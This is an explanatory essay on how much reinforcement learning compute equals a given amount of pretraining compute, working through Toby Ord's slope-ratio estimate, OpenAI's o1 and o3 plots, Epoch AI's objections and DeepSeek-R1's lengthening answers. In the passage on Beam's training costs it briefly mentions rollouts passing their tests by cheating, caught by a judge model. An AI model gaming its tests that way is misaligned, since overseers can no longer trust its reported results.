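# Estimating the exchange rate between reinforcement learning compute and pretraining compute

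## What it means to trade reinforcement learning compute for pretraining compute

Most of the computing power used to train large language models goes to two stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In RL, it attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. The exchange rate between the two is the amount of RL compute that produces the same improvement as a given amount of pretraining compute. It matters for deciding how to divide compute between the stages, and for estimating how much more progress RL can deliver now that it requires substantial compute. People use the phrase for at least three different quantities, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

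### The two kinds of training

A language model processes and generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model is given trillions of tokens of text in batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it predicts the next token better. Researchers measure the compute used in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. By the usual count, which Cameron Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, passing one token forward through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, and the backward pass that works out the corrections takes twice that, so pretraining on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24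 FLOP.

A short phase of supervised fine-tuning usually follows, in which the model imitates worked examples. The next stage is RL with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a checker tests whether the result is correct (for example, whether the number matches or the code passes its tests), and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm in published work, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

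Inference compute is a third quantity, the operations spent each time the finished model answers, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Its effect is hard to separate from that of RL because RL teaches models to reason at greater length. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Reflection AI found that after RL, Beam scored higher at comparable output lengths and also kept improving with longer outputs over a wider range. The measured benefit of RL includes both effects if answers are allowed to lengthen, but only the first if their length is held fixed.

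The score in these comparisons is usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Some studies also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. (That k is unrelated to the slope ratio k below.)

Charts of such scores nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten. This convention comes from pretraining, where a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls as a power of compute. Wolfe describes early experiments in which this pattern held over eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million). The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but on ordinary axes it drops and then seems to go flat. Benchmark scores often behave similarly through the middle of their range, with each tenfold increase in compute adding roughly the same number of points.

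### Three quantities under one name

A simple log-linear model helps to keep the meanings apart:

score = r + a·log10(pretraining compute) + b·log10(RL compute)

Here r is a constant, a is the number of points that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds, and b is the number that a tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The model is only an illustration, with example values of a = 15 and b = 5.

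The *slope ratio*, k = a/b, is the number of orders of magnitude of RL compute that match one order of magnitude of pretraining compute. Here k is 3, close to the estimate in Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). A 100-fold increase in pretraining compute adds 30 points. RL adds 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so matching that gain takes six orders of magnitude, or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

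A *constant multiplier* is a fixed factor by which one kind of compute is less effective or more expensive than the other at every scale. Examples include the claims that an RL FLOP is a tenth as effective as it should be and that it costs three times as much money as a pretraining FLOP. Neither claim implies anything about k.

The *marginal rate* is the gain from one more FLOP of RL divided by the gain from one more FLOP of pretraining, at a given budget. Let P be pretraining compute and R be RL compute. The slope of a logarithm is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so an extra FLOP of RL adds points in proportion to b/R, and an extra FLOP of pretraining adds points in proportion to a/P. The marginal rate is therefore P/(kR), which equals (1 − s)/(k·s) if s is RL's share of all training compute.

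| RL share | Marginal rate, k = 1 | Marginal rate, k = 2 | Marginal rate, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 49.5 | 33 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 33% | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

With k = 3, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes a million-fold increase in RL compute. Yet when RL is 1% of total training compute, one more FLOP of RL adds 33 times as much performance as one more FLOP of pretraining. Both are true because the slope ratio describes changes over many orders of magnitude, while the marginal rate describes the next FLOP. At the 1% share, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points and raises total training compute by 9%. Getting the same 5 points from pretraining means multiplying pretraining compute by about 2.15, which more than doubles the total. At a 50% share, pretraining takes less additional compute, since the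 tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5 and the equivalent increase in pretraining multiplies it by about 1.6.

Some researchers express their results as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match the effect of another improvement. In the log-linear model, the slope ratio k determines this gain, so with k = 3, a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

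### The best split of a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget gains by moving compute from pretraining to RL when the marginal rate is above 1, and by moving it back when the rate is below 1. The best split is where the rate equals 1, which happens when P = kR. The best RL share is therefore 1/(1 + k), which is 25% for k = 3, 33% for k = 2 and 50% for k = 1. In this model, the best share does not depend on the size of the budget.

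A constant multiplier on RL efficiency also has no effect on the best split. Suppose each RL FLOP does only 1/m of the useful work. The RL term becomes b·log10(R/m), which is b·log10(R) minus b·log10(m). The second part is a fixed penalty that does not depend on how the developer splits the budget. With m = 10 and the numbers above, every score falls by 5 points and the best RL share stays at 25%. Lower efficiency is no reason to spend less of the budget on RL, because with logarithmic returns, 10% more RL compute adds the same number of points however efficient each FLOP is.

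If the multiplier reflects a difference in price, the formula gives the best share of spending rather than of FLOP. If k = 3 and RL FLOP cost three times as much as pretraining FLOP, RL should still get 25% of the money, which buys only 10% of the total FLOP.

A developer who misses the best split by a moderate amount needs only a little more compute to get the same score. With k = 3, a developer with a 10% RL share would need about 10% more total compute to match the score at the best split, and one with a 50% share would need about 14% more. But a developer with a 1% share would need about 80% more.

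### Where the log-linear model breaks

The formula has no ceiling, so it can predict impossible scores. A 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would take the example model from 60% to 105%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) treats the straight line as a local approximation to an S-shaped curve that flattens toward a limit, and uses it only for runs still well short of that limit. The formula also fails at the low end, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as RL compute approaches zero, whereas real models score something before RL begins. The very high marginal rates at tiny RL shares are therefore somewhat suspect.

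The more interesting failure is that adding the two terms assumes RL works equally well on any pretrained model. In experiments with small chess-playing models, Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in RL compute produced a larger gain when the model had more pretraining. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to spend compute within RL, likewise reports that returns depend on how the base model and the mix of problems fit together, as well as on total compute, and contrasts this with pretraining.

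*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies single-layer networks simple enough to analyze with equations. In the RL stage, the network makes a series of decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions, a network that gets each one right 60% of the time earns a reward in about 5% of its attempts, compared with about 53% at 90% accuracy. RL therefore has almost nothing to learn from when the network starts out weak, and better preparation makes each later attempt more informative. When Patel and colleagues searched for the best division of compute among pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, pretraining took the largest share, and the RL share first rose and then fell as the total budget grew. These networks are very different from real language models (for example, the pretrained part stays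 frozen), so the shape of that curve may not carry over. The result still shows that a constant best share depends on the log-linear assumption and need not hold once the stages interact.

### Why RL compute is hard to count

All of this assumes that R is known. For pretraining, 6ND is a good enough estimate, but RL compute has more parts. Shen and colleagues count 2N operations per token for generating the attempts, 6N for the training update, and another 2N if a frozen reference copy of the model also scores the attempts, as some versions of the algorithm require. That makes 8N or 10N per token. Others count fewer operations. For example, *Planner-R1* (2025), a paper on training small models to plan with tools, counts only the updates and omits generation and the reference pass, which together make up 40% of the 10N total.

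Some attempts also teach the model nothing. GRPO learns from differences between attempts in a group, so a group in which every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, gives no signal. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the problem and G is the number of attempts. For eight attempts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 43% when p is 0.9. One remedy is to keep generating until the group has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of attempts this takes as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

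Papers that use this remedy normally report the number of learning steps, but training typically takes five times as many sampling steps, according to the same source. If the discarded attempts are as long as the others, generation takes 10N per token kept instead of the 2N in the simple count, which doubles the total from 8N to 16N. Beam's training also discarded attempts, but it did so because they ran past their deadlines.

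Counting GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) gives another answer, because generation uses the hardware inefficiently. Pretraining processes many tokens in parallel, while generation produces them one after another and the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a tool for planning such workloads, assumes that an A100 processor reaches 38% of its peak arithmetic speed when reading input and 18% when generating. For the newer H100, it assumes 45% and 30%.

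Attempts also vary widely in length. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly one in five training steps included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. In systems that wait for a whole batch to finish, the slowest attempts hold up the rest. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that the last few long attempts accounted for 30–80% of generation time, while most of the processors were nearly idle. Reflection AI avoided the wait by letting training continue while some rollouts were unfinished, though *TAILROLL* (2026) finds that this kind of asynchronous training does not eliminate the idle time.

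Measurements of the whole RL step support this. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that generation took 65–72% of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025), with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. Generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations in the 8N count, so if it takes 70% of the time, an hour of generation does about a seventh as much arithmetic as an hour of the rest of the step.

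RL's share of Beam's training compute depends heavily on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. RL used about 10,500 of the same kind for four weeks, or 7.1 million GPU-hours, which was 69% of the total. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cautions that RL's share of FLOP is smaller than its share of GPU-hours. The FLOP share can be roughly estimated for Beam. At the largest configuration, only 1,920 GPUs were doing updates, while 8,576 generated attempts. If the 1,920 ran throughout at 8–14% of peak speed, the range Reflection AI reports for an earlier stage of training on long texts, the updates took 0.8–1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a third for generation puts the RL share at 24–36% of FLOP. The assumption is loose, since the GPUs doing updates may have sat waiting for rollouts, and the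 models generating those rollouts had to reread long histories, which adds operations this estimate omits. Still, in the log-linear model with k = 3, another unit of RL is worth about 0.15 times as much as a unit of pretraining when measured in GPU-hours, and 0.6 to 1.0 times as much when measured in FLOP.

Measuring in money includes costs that a count of the model's own operations leaves out. Beam's RL needed isolated environments where the model could run code, spread over more than 20 clusters, and a separate judge model to catch attempts that passed their tests by cheating. Reflection AI also bought some tasks from vendors, at prices it calls expensive, and discarded most of the several million tasks it had gathered.

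These extras may not raise the cost of RL by the same factor at every scale. *TAILROLL* finds that generation takes a larger share of the time as responses lengthen, and responses often lengthen as RL proceeds. If the factor were constant, k would be the same in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. But if the dollar cost of an RL FLOP doubled with each tenfold increase in RL compute, a slope ratio of 3 in FLOP would become 3.9 in dollars.

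## OpenAI's o1 and o3 training plots and Toby Ord's estimate

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, reached a slope ratio of 3 by combining two exchange rates. He took the rate between RL compute and inference compute from OpenAI's training plots, and the rate between inference compute and pretraining compute from older studies. The first rate, about two orders of magnitude of RL compute for one of inference compute, holds up fairly well for the models OpenAI trained in 2024 and 2025. The second is less well supported, because the older studies mostly point to a lower figure than Ord used and few measured the kind of inference that reasoning models do.

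### What OpenAI plotted

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that had learned through RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contains two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high school students. The left plot shows accuracy against RL compute and the right plot shows it against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. In both, the points climb in a roughly straight line. The finished model scored 74% on the 2024 exams, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

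OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. Ord judged from their logarithmic scale that each covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's longer version of the argument, reproduces a copy of the plots in which OpenAI had labeled the relative amounts of compute, and the labels confirm this reading. The absolute amounts remain unknown, but estimating k doesn't require them, since a slope depends only on relative compute. The marginal rate, P/(kR), does depend on how much RL compute OpenAI had used, so nobody can calculate it from these plots.

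A third plot appeared in April 2025, in the livestream that launched o1's successor, o3. It shows AIME scores for o1 over three orders of magnitude of compute and for o3 over one more. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. *How far can reasoning models scale*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute and not total training compute. The first o1 point scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were total training compute, the model would probably fail at AIME altogether, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 on top of pretraining that had barely started.

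### From the plots to the RL-to-inference rate

In the right-hand plot, 100 times as much inference compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per order of magnitude. In the left-hand plot, 100 times as much RL compute raises it from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude. The RL line is a little over half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, and that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

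The ratio of two is rounded. At 16.5 points per order of magnitude, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much compute, and the ratio is 1.8. But the underlying curve is S-shaped and steepest in the middle, and the RL points lie nearer the middle than the inference points do. A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, gives a ratio of 2.0 when drawn through the same four readings, so two is a fair summary.

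Ord then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The table gives the ratio each comparison implies. The ratios for the two training plots are based on a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute.

| Comparison | RL increase | Basis for the RL increase | Equivalent inference increase | Orders of RL per order of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 plots | 100x | Chart axis | about 13x | 1.8 |
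| o3 training curve | 10,000x | Chart axis | about 120x | 1.9 |
| o1 to o3, tokens saved | 10x | OpenAI's statement | about 3x | 2.1 |
| o3 to GPT-5, tokens saved | 10x | Assumed | about 3x | 2.1 |

These four measurements are not independent. The o3 training curve rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the first three cover o1 again, tested on another version of the same exam. Only the last comes from a new model, and its score is close enough to 100% that the curve should be flattening.

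The token savings are a better test because they cover other models and, for GPT-5, other subjects. If an order of magnitude more RL compute improves scores as much as half an order of magnitude more inference compute, a model with ten times the RL compute should match its predecessor's scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord measured roughly this saving between o1 and o3. There is good evidence that RL compute grew tenfold between those two models, since OpenAI (2025) wrote of "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" when it announced o3.

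Still, o3 differed from o1 in more than the amount of RL. OpenAI had also trained it to use tools such as web search and code execution, and Epoch AI says that better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models up to that point. If these changes produced some of the token savings, the extra RL compute reduced token use by less than a factor of three, and the ratio is higher than 2.1. The horizontal axis may also show cost rather than tokens. OpenAI titled its comparison of the two models "Cost vs performance", and on a chart of cost, a lower price per token looks the same as using fewer tokens.

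The GPT-5 comparison is a weak test of Ord's estimate because it assumes that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3. Ord found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He says only that these savings would fit a tenfold increase in RL compute. If GPT-5 had three times o3's RL compute, the ratio would be 1, and if it had 100 times as much, the ratio would be about 4.

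Ord has more evidence for the inference trend than for the RL trend. Ord finds the same rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME benchmark, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. For RL, OpenAI's AIME curves are the only ones Ord could find from a leading developer. Ord suggests that other companies can't be getting much better returns from RL, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, because a company could reach the same scores with a different mix of pretraining, data and RL.

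### Two ways the rate could be wrong

OpenAI did not say how long o1's answers were at each point in the left plot. If they got longer as training went on, the plot overstates how much RL raises scores at a fixed answer length. On the right-hand plot, doubling inference compute adds about 9 points. If answer length doubled over the two orders of magnitude shown in the left plot, RL itself would account for 24 of the 33 points, and the ratio would be 2.5. OpenAI said that o3 increased reasoning at inference time along with training compute, so answers probably got somewhat longer between o1 and o3. The comparison of token savings avoids this problem because it compares the two models at equal scores.

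Some of OpenAI's other results suggest the opposite. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 given extra RL on coding for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. The model wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem. It scored 213 points under the official limit of 50 submissions and 362 when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000. A version of o3 scored 396 within the official limit, choosing from about 1,000 solutions to each whole problem.

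So o3 did better with a tenth as many attempts or fewer. If its attempts were no longer than o1-ioi's, and if it had about ten times the RL compute, then an order of magnitude of RL compute replaced at least an order of magnitude of inference compute, at least twice Ord's figure. Both conditions are doubtful. OpenAI does not report the length of the attempts, and this o3 had also trained on newer data. But the example shows that the rate can depend on how a model uses its inference compute. A model can write thousands of separate solutions or reason for longer about one, and there is no reason to expect RL to replace both equally well.

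### From inference compute to pretraining compute

OpenAI's plots contain no information about pretraining, so Ord starts from the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which multiplied pretraining compute by about 100, and asks how much RL would give a similar boost. He cites two studies as estimating that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute takes a 100-fold increase in RL compute to match, so matching one GPT-sized jump takes a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute, which gives k = 3.

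Neither study gives an exchange rate of 1,000 for 100. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a search through future moves and learns entirely by playing against itself. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and rated their strength by having them play one another.

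Jones varied how many positions agents for the 9×9 board could search before each move, from 1 to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the inference compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position. A 100-fold increase in training compute is therefore worth about a 225-fold increase in inference compute. If the RL-to-inference rate is 2, matching that 100-fold increase takes about 51,000 times as much RL compute, about a twentieth of Ord's figure, and the slope ratio falls from 3 to about 2.4.

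The larger problem is that these agents had no pretraining. All of their training was RL, so Jones measured an exchange rate between RL and inference. An order of magnitude more RL compute is worth 1.18 orders of magnitude more inference compute in Hex, but half an order in Ord's reading of o1. The Hex result doesn't refute Ord's reading, since an agent learning Hex from random play has little in common with a language model that already knows a lot of mathematics. For the same reason, Hex is a poor guide to the value of pretraining on text. The Hex runs were also far smaller, with the largest on the 9×9 board using about 10^17 operations, compared with the roughly 10^25 FLOP that Ord gives for pretraining leading language models.

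The other study, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, compares several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the results. For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the largest range over which it works. Training a smaller model for longer trades 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 0.7 of inference compute. Tree search in games trades 1.6 for 1.6, and pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, trades about 1 for 1. Repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks one, trades 3 for 6 when checking takes few resources and 1 for 1.45 when it takes many.

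Their rule of thumb is that saving one order of magnitude of either kind of compute requires "somewhat more than" one extra order of magnitude of the other. Epoch AI rounds this to one for one, which would make k equal to 2. Ord's 1.5 is the midpoint of a range from his earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he read the same two studies as supporting one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of pretraining compute.

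The Villalobos and Atkinson table has no number for chain of thought, the technique that o1 uses. Ord therefore measures the value of RL in reasoning tokens, then converts it to pretraining at the rates for tree search, pruning and repeated sampling. The programming contest suggests that we can't assume an order of magnitude of inference is worth the same for each technique.

### A check on reasoning models

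A more recent analysis avoids that mismatch. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped language models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores in each group at different token budgets. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the group with more. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders. The factor of 14.4 is very close to the result for Hex, probably by coincidence.

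This is the most relevant evidence for the inference-to-pretraining rate, but it is observational. The groups contain models from different developers and dates, so those with more training compute may also have had better data and RL. The rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which had about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools in conversation with a user, the smaller model gained more. When two models' gains per token differ this much, the amount of inference that extra pretraining is worth depends on the score.

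*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated sampling. Smaller models use less compute per attempt but are weaker, and the benefit of more attempts is a highly nonlinear function of the quality of each attempt. A single conversion rate can therefore apply only within a limited range.

The value of k also depends on whether inference is measured in tokens or compute. Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, but a larger model uses more compute per token. Under the common rule that model size and training data should grow equally, ten times the pretraining compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. With an RL-to-inference rate of 2, k is 2.3 if tokens per answer are held fixed and 1.3 if compute per answer is held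 fixed. In practice, developers make their models smaller than this rule suggests, so the gap between the two numbers may be narrower. But someone who cares about the cost of running a model should value pretraining less than k = 2.3 implies, because part of its benefit comes from making the model larger, which raises the cost per token.

### The estimate recomputed

The next table keeps the RL-to-inference rate at 2, holds tokens fixed in the two GPQA rows, and changes only the conversion to pretraining.

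| Evidence for the conversion | Orders of inference per order of training | k | RL increase matching 100x pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 0.58 | 1.2 | about 200x |
| Tree search in several games, or pruning | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10,000x |
| Reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, from the token counts | 1.16 | 2.3 | 43,000x |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.18 | 2.4 | 51,000x |
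| Reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, as reported | 1.4 | 2.8 | 400,000x |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1.45 | 2.9 | 630,000x |
| 1,000x inference for 100x training | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1,000,000x |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100,000,000x |

The rows should not be weighted equally, because the extreme values come from overtraining small models and from sampling with a checker that uses little compute, neither of which resembles longer reasoning. The GPQA comparison is closer to longer reasoning, and its token counts give a k of about 2.3. Ord's estimate of 3 is within the range but toward the high end.

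Small changes in k have a large effect on the last column because k is an exponent. Lowering k from 3 to 2.3 divides the 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump by more than 20. The same change has much less effect on how a developer would divide a budget. In the log-linear model, it raises the best RL share from 25% to 30%.

### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) advised treating Ord's 10,000-fold figure for RL "with a grain of salt". It agrees with much of his argument, including that extra inference is often more efficient than extra RL for solving tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, but questions the slope of the RL line.

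OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the labeled copy of the plots largely resolves this because it gives the relative amounts, which are all the estimate needs. A stronger objection is that the slopes come from a small number of data points. If the readings from the small RL chart were off by three points at each end of the line, the true gain could be 27 or 39 points instead of 33. The ratio of RL to inference would then be 2.2 or 1.5, which is not a dramatic change. But with Ord's own conversion to pretraining, the RL increase that matches a GPT-sized jump would be 4.6 million-fold or 41,000-fold, and these differ by a factor of about 100.

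Epoch AI's most important objection is that the plots describe early training recipes. RL was still a small part of the cost of training when OpenAI made o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to tune it for efficiency. Better algorithms and training tasks have probably made the line steeper since then. Epoch AI cites ScaleRL, an open study in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at far smaller scales than o1.

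Not every improvement would lower k. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), another essay by Ord, distinguishes between moving such a line to the left and making it steeper. A recipe that only moves the line reduces the compute needed by a constant factor and leaves k unchanged. A recipe that doubled the slope of the RL line without changing the inference line would cut the RL-to-inference rate to 1 and Ord's k to 1.5. Matching a GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 times as much RL compute, or about 200 times as much with the conversion from GPQA token counts.

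Ord's reading of o1 and o3 therefore mostly holds as a description of those models, but the objection seriously weakens any forecast that extends the same slope to later ones, including Ord's prediction that the period of scaling RL with little added compute is nearly over. The objection does not affect the conversion from inference compute to pretraining compute, which Epoch AI does not discuss and which has its own problems.

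Ord's explanation for the shallow slope is also incomplete. Ord notes that the result fits the fact that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. But a fixed shortfall is a constant multiplier, so it would lower the RL line without flattening it. The shortfall could produce a slope ratio above 1 only if it grew during training, as it would if rollouts kept getting longer while each still earned a single reward.

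## DeepSeek-R1's lengthening answers and a lower estimate

In the online discussion of Ord's essay, a commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob guessed that the slope ratio is between 1.5 and 2, lower than Ord's 3. Jacob argued that RL gives worse returns as training goes on, partly because answers keep getting longer and partly because developers reuse a limited set of tasks. The training record of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers a rough check of the first cause. Longer answers could explain a slope ratio of almost 2, but probably not 3.

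### A shift or a change of slope

Jacob objected that the information shortfall Ord cited, even if it is 10,000-fold, is only a constant multiplier. It shifts the RL line four orders of magnitude to the right on a logarithmic axis but doesn't change its slope.

A shallower slope requires a disadvantage that grows during training, and does so faster than any similar decline in pretraining. Ord accepted this, replying that he had loosely connected two effects that both looked very large, and that the theory did not have the right shape to explain the measurements.

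### Three ways returns could get worse

Jacob suggested three causes. The first is that a model learns little from a nearly certain outcome. If the model solves a problem with probability p, each attempt's result carries −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p) bits of information, or 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Jacob was unsure whether this hurts RL more than pretraining, where the next token also becomes easier to predict as the model improves. Developers can compensate in both cases by using harder material, but harder problems usually need longer answers, which makes the next cause worse.

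Longer answers make RL less efficient relative to pretraining. In pretraining, every token has its own prediction error, however long the document is. In RL, a whole rollout typically earns one reward, often just pass or fail, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a rollout can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that early reasoning models gained less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens generated. He bases this partly on the first version of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem. The version from May 2025 used about 23,000.

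The last cause is overfitting. If the training tasks differ from the benchmark, further training on them improves benchmark performance less and less. Jacob thought overfitting made RL less effective at the time, but that more and better tasks would reduce it. While RL compute was a tiny part of the budget, adding compute cost less than building new tasks. As RL gets expensive, developers have more reason to spend on tasks too, and Jacob expected the slope to move back toward pretraining's.

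### How longer answers flatten the line

The curve that Ord and Jacob discussed comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained with RL directly after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended only on correct answers and the required format, and the answers got steadily longer anyway. Ord read the chart as a linear increase from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps, or roughly one extra token per step. (He called the steps episodes, but each one is an update based on 512 rollouts. Since that number stayed fixed, the argument is unaffected.)

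Let n be the number of training steps. If answer length is proportional to n, so is the compute used in each step, and total RL compute grows as n². The number of steps therefore grows only as the square root of RL compute. If the score rises by c points for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by c/2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is half the slope at a fixed answer length. More generally, if length grows as n to the power j, total compute grows as n to the power j + 1, and the slope is divided by j + 1.

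For example, suppose that each tenfold increase in steps adds 10 points. At a fixed answer length, 100 times as much RL compute allows 100 times as many steps and adds 20 points. If length grows in proportion to steps, the same compute allows only ten times as many steps and adds 10 points, because the answers are also ten times as long by the end. A 20-point gain then takes 10,000 times as much compute.

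The next table assumes that RL would have the same slope as pretraining if answers stayed the same length.

| How answer length grows | Extra steps from 100x RL compute | k | RL increase matching 100x pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (j = 0) | 100x | 1 | 100x |
| As the square root of steps (j = 0.5) | 22x | 1.5 | 1,000x |
| In proportion to steps (j = 1) | 10x | 2 | 10,000x |
| As the square of steps (j = 2) | 4.6x | 3 | 1,000,000x |

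Answers would have to grow as the square of the number of steps to produce Ord's estimate of 3 in this way. R1-Zero's answers did not quite grow even in proportion to steps, because they started at 500 tokens rather than zero. On Ord's reading of the chart, going from 80 to 800 steps multiplied the total number of tokens generated by 17, which flattens the slope by a factor of 1.2. Going from 800 to 8,000 steps multiplied the total by 51, which gives a factor of 1.7, so the factor approaches 2 only late in the run.

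Counting tokens slightly understates the effect, because the model must also relate each new token to all the earlier ones. In very long answers, this takes up most of the compute, and the compute per answer grows as the square of its length. Proportional lengthening would then make total compute grow as n³ and raise k to 3. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) proposes avoiding this by having the model reason in chunks of a fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens, and carry only a limited summary from one chunk to the next. Training compute then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This removes the additional flattening, but the model still gets only one reward per answer as answers lengthen.

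The derivation also assumes that the score depends only on the number of steps, but longer answers tend to raise scores as well as compute use. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap, and both answer length and performance jumped. Over the whole run, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An 18-fold increase in length is 1.26 orders of magnitude, which would be worth about 38 points at the rate in OpenAI's o1 inference plot, or more than half of R1-Zero's gain. This estimate is rough because the length chart covers training questions instead of AIME, and o1's rate may not apply to a different model.

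Suppose a tenfold increase in answer length adds d points on its own. With length proportional to steps, each tenfold increase in RL compute then adds (c + d)/2 points, compared with c points at a fixed length. Letting answers grow therefore flattens the measured line if d is smaller than c. If d is larger, the line gets steeper, but the developer also pays for the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

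### The estimate of 1.5 to 2

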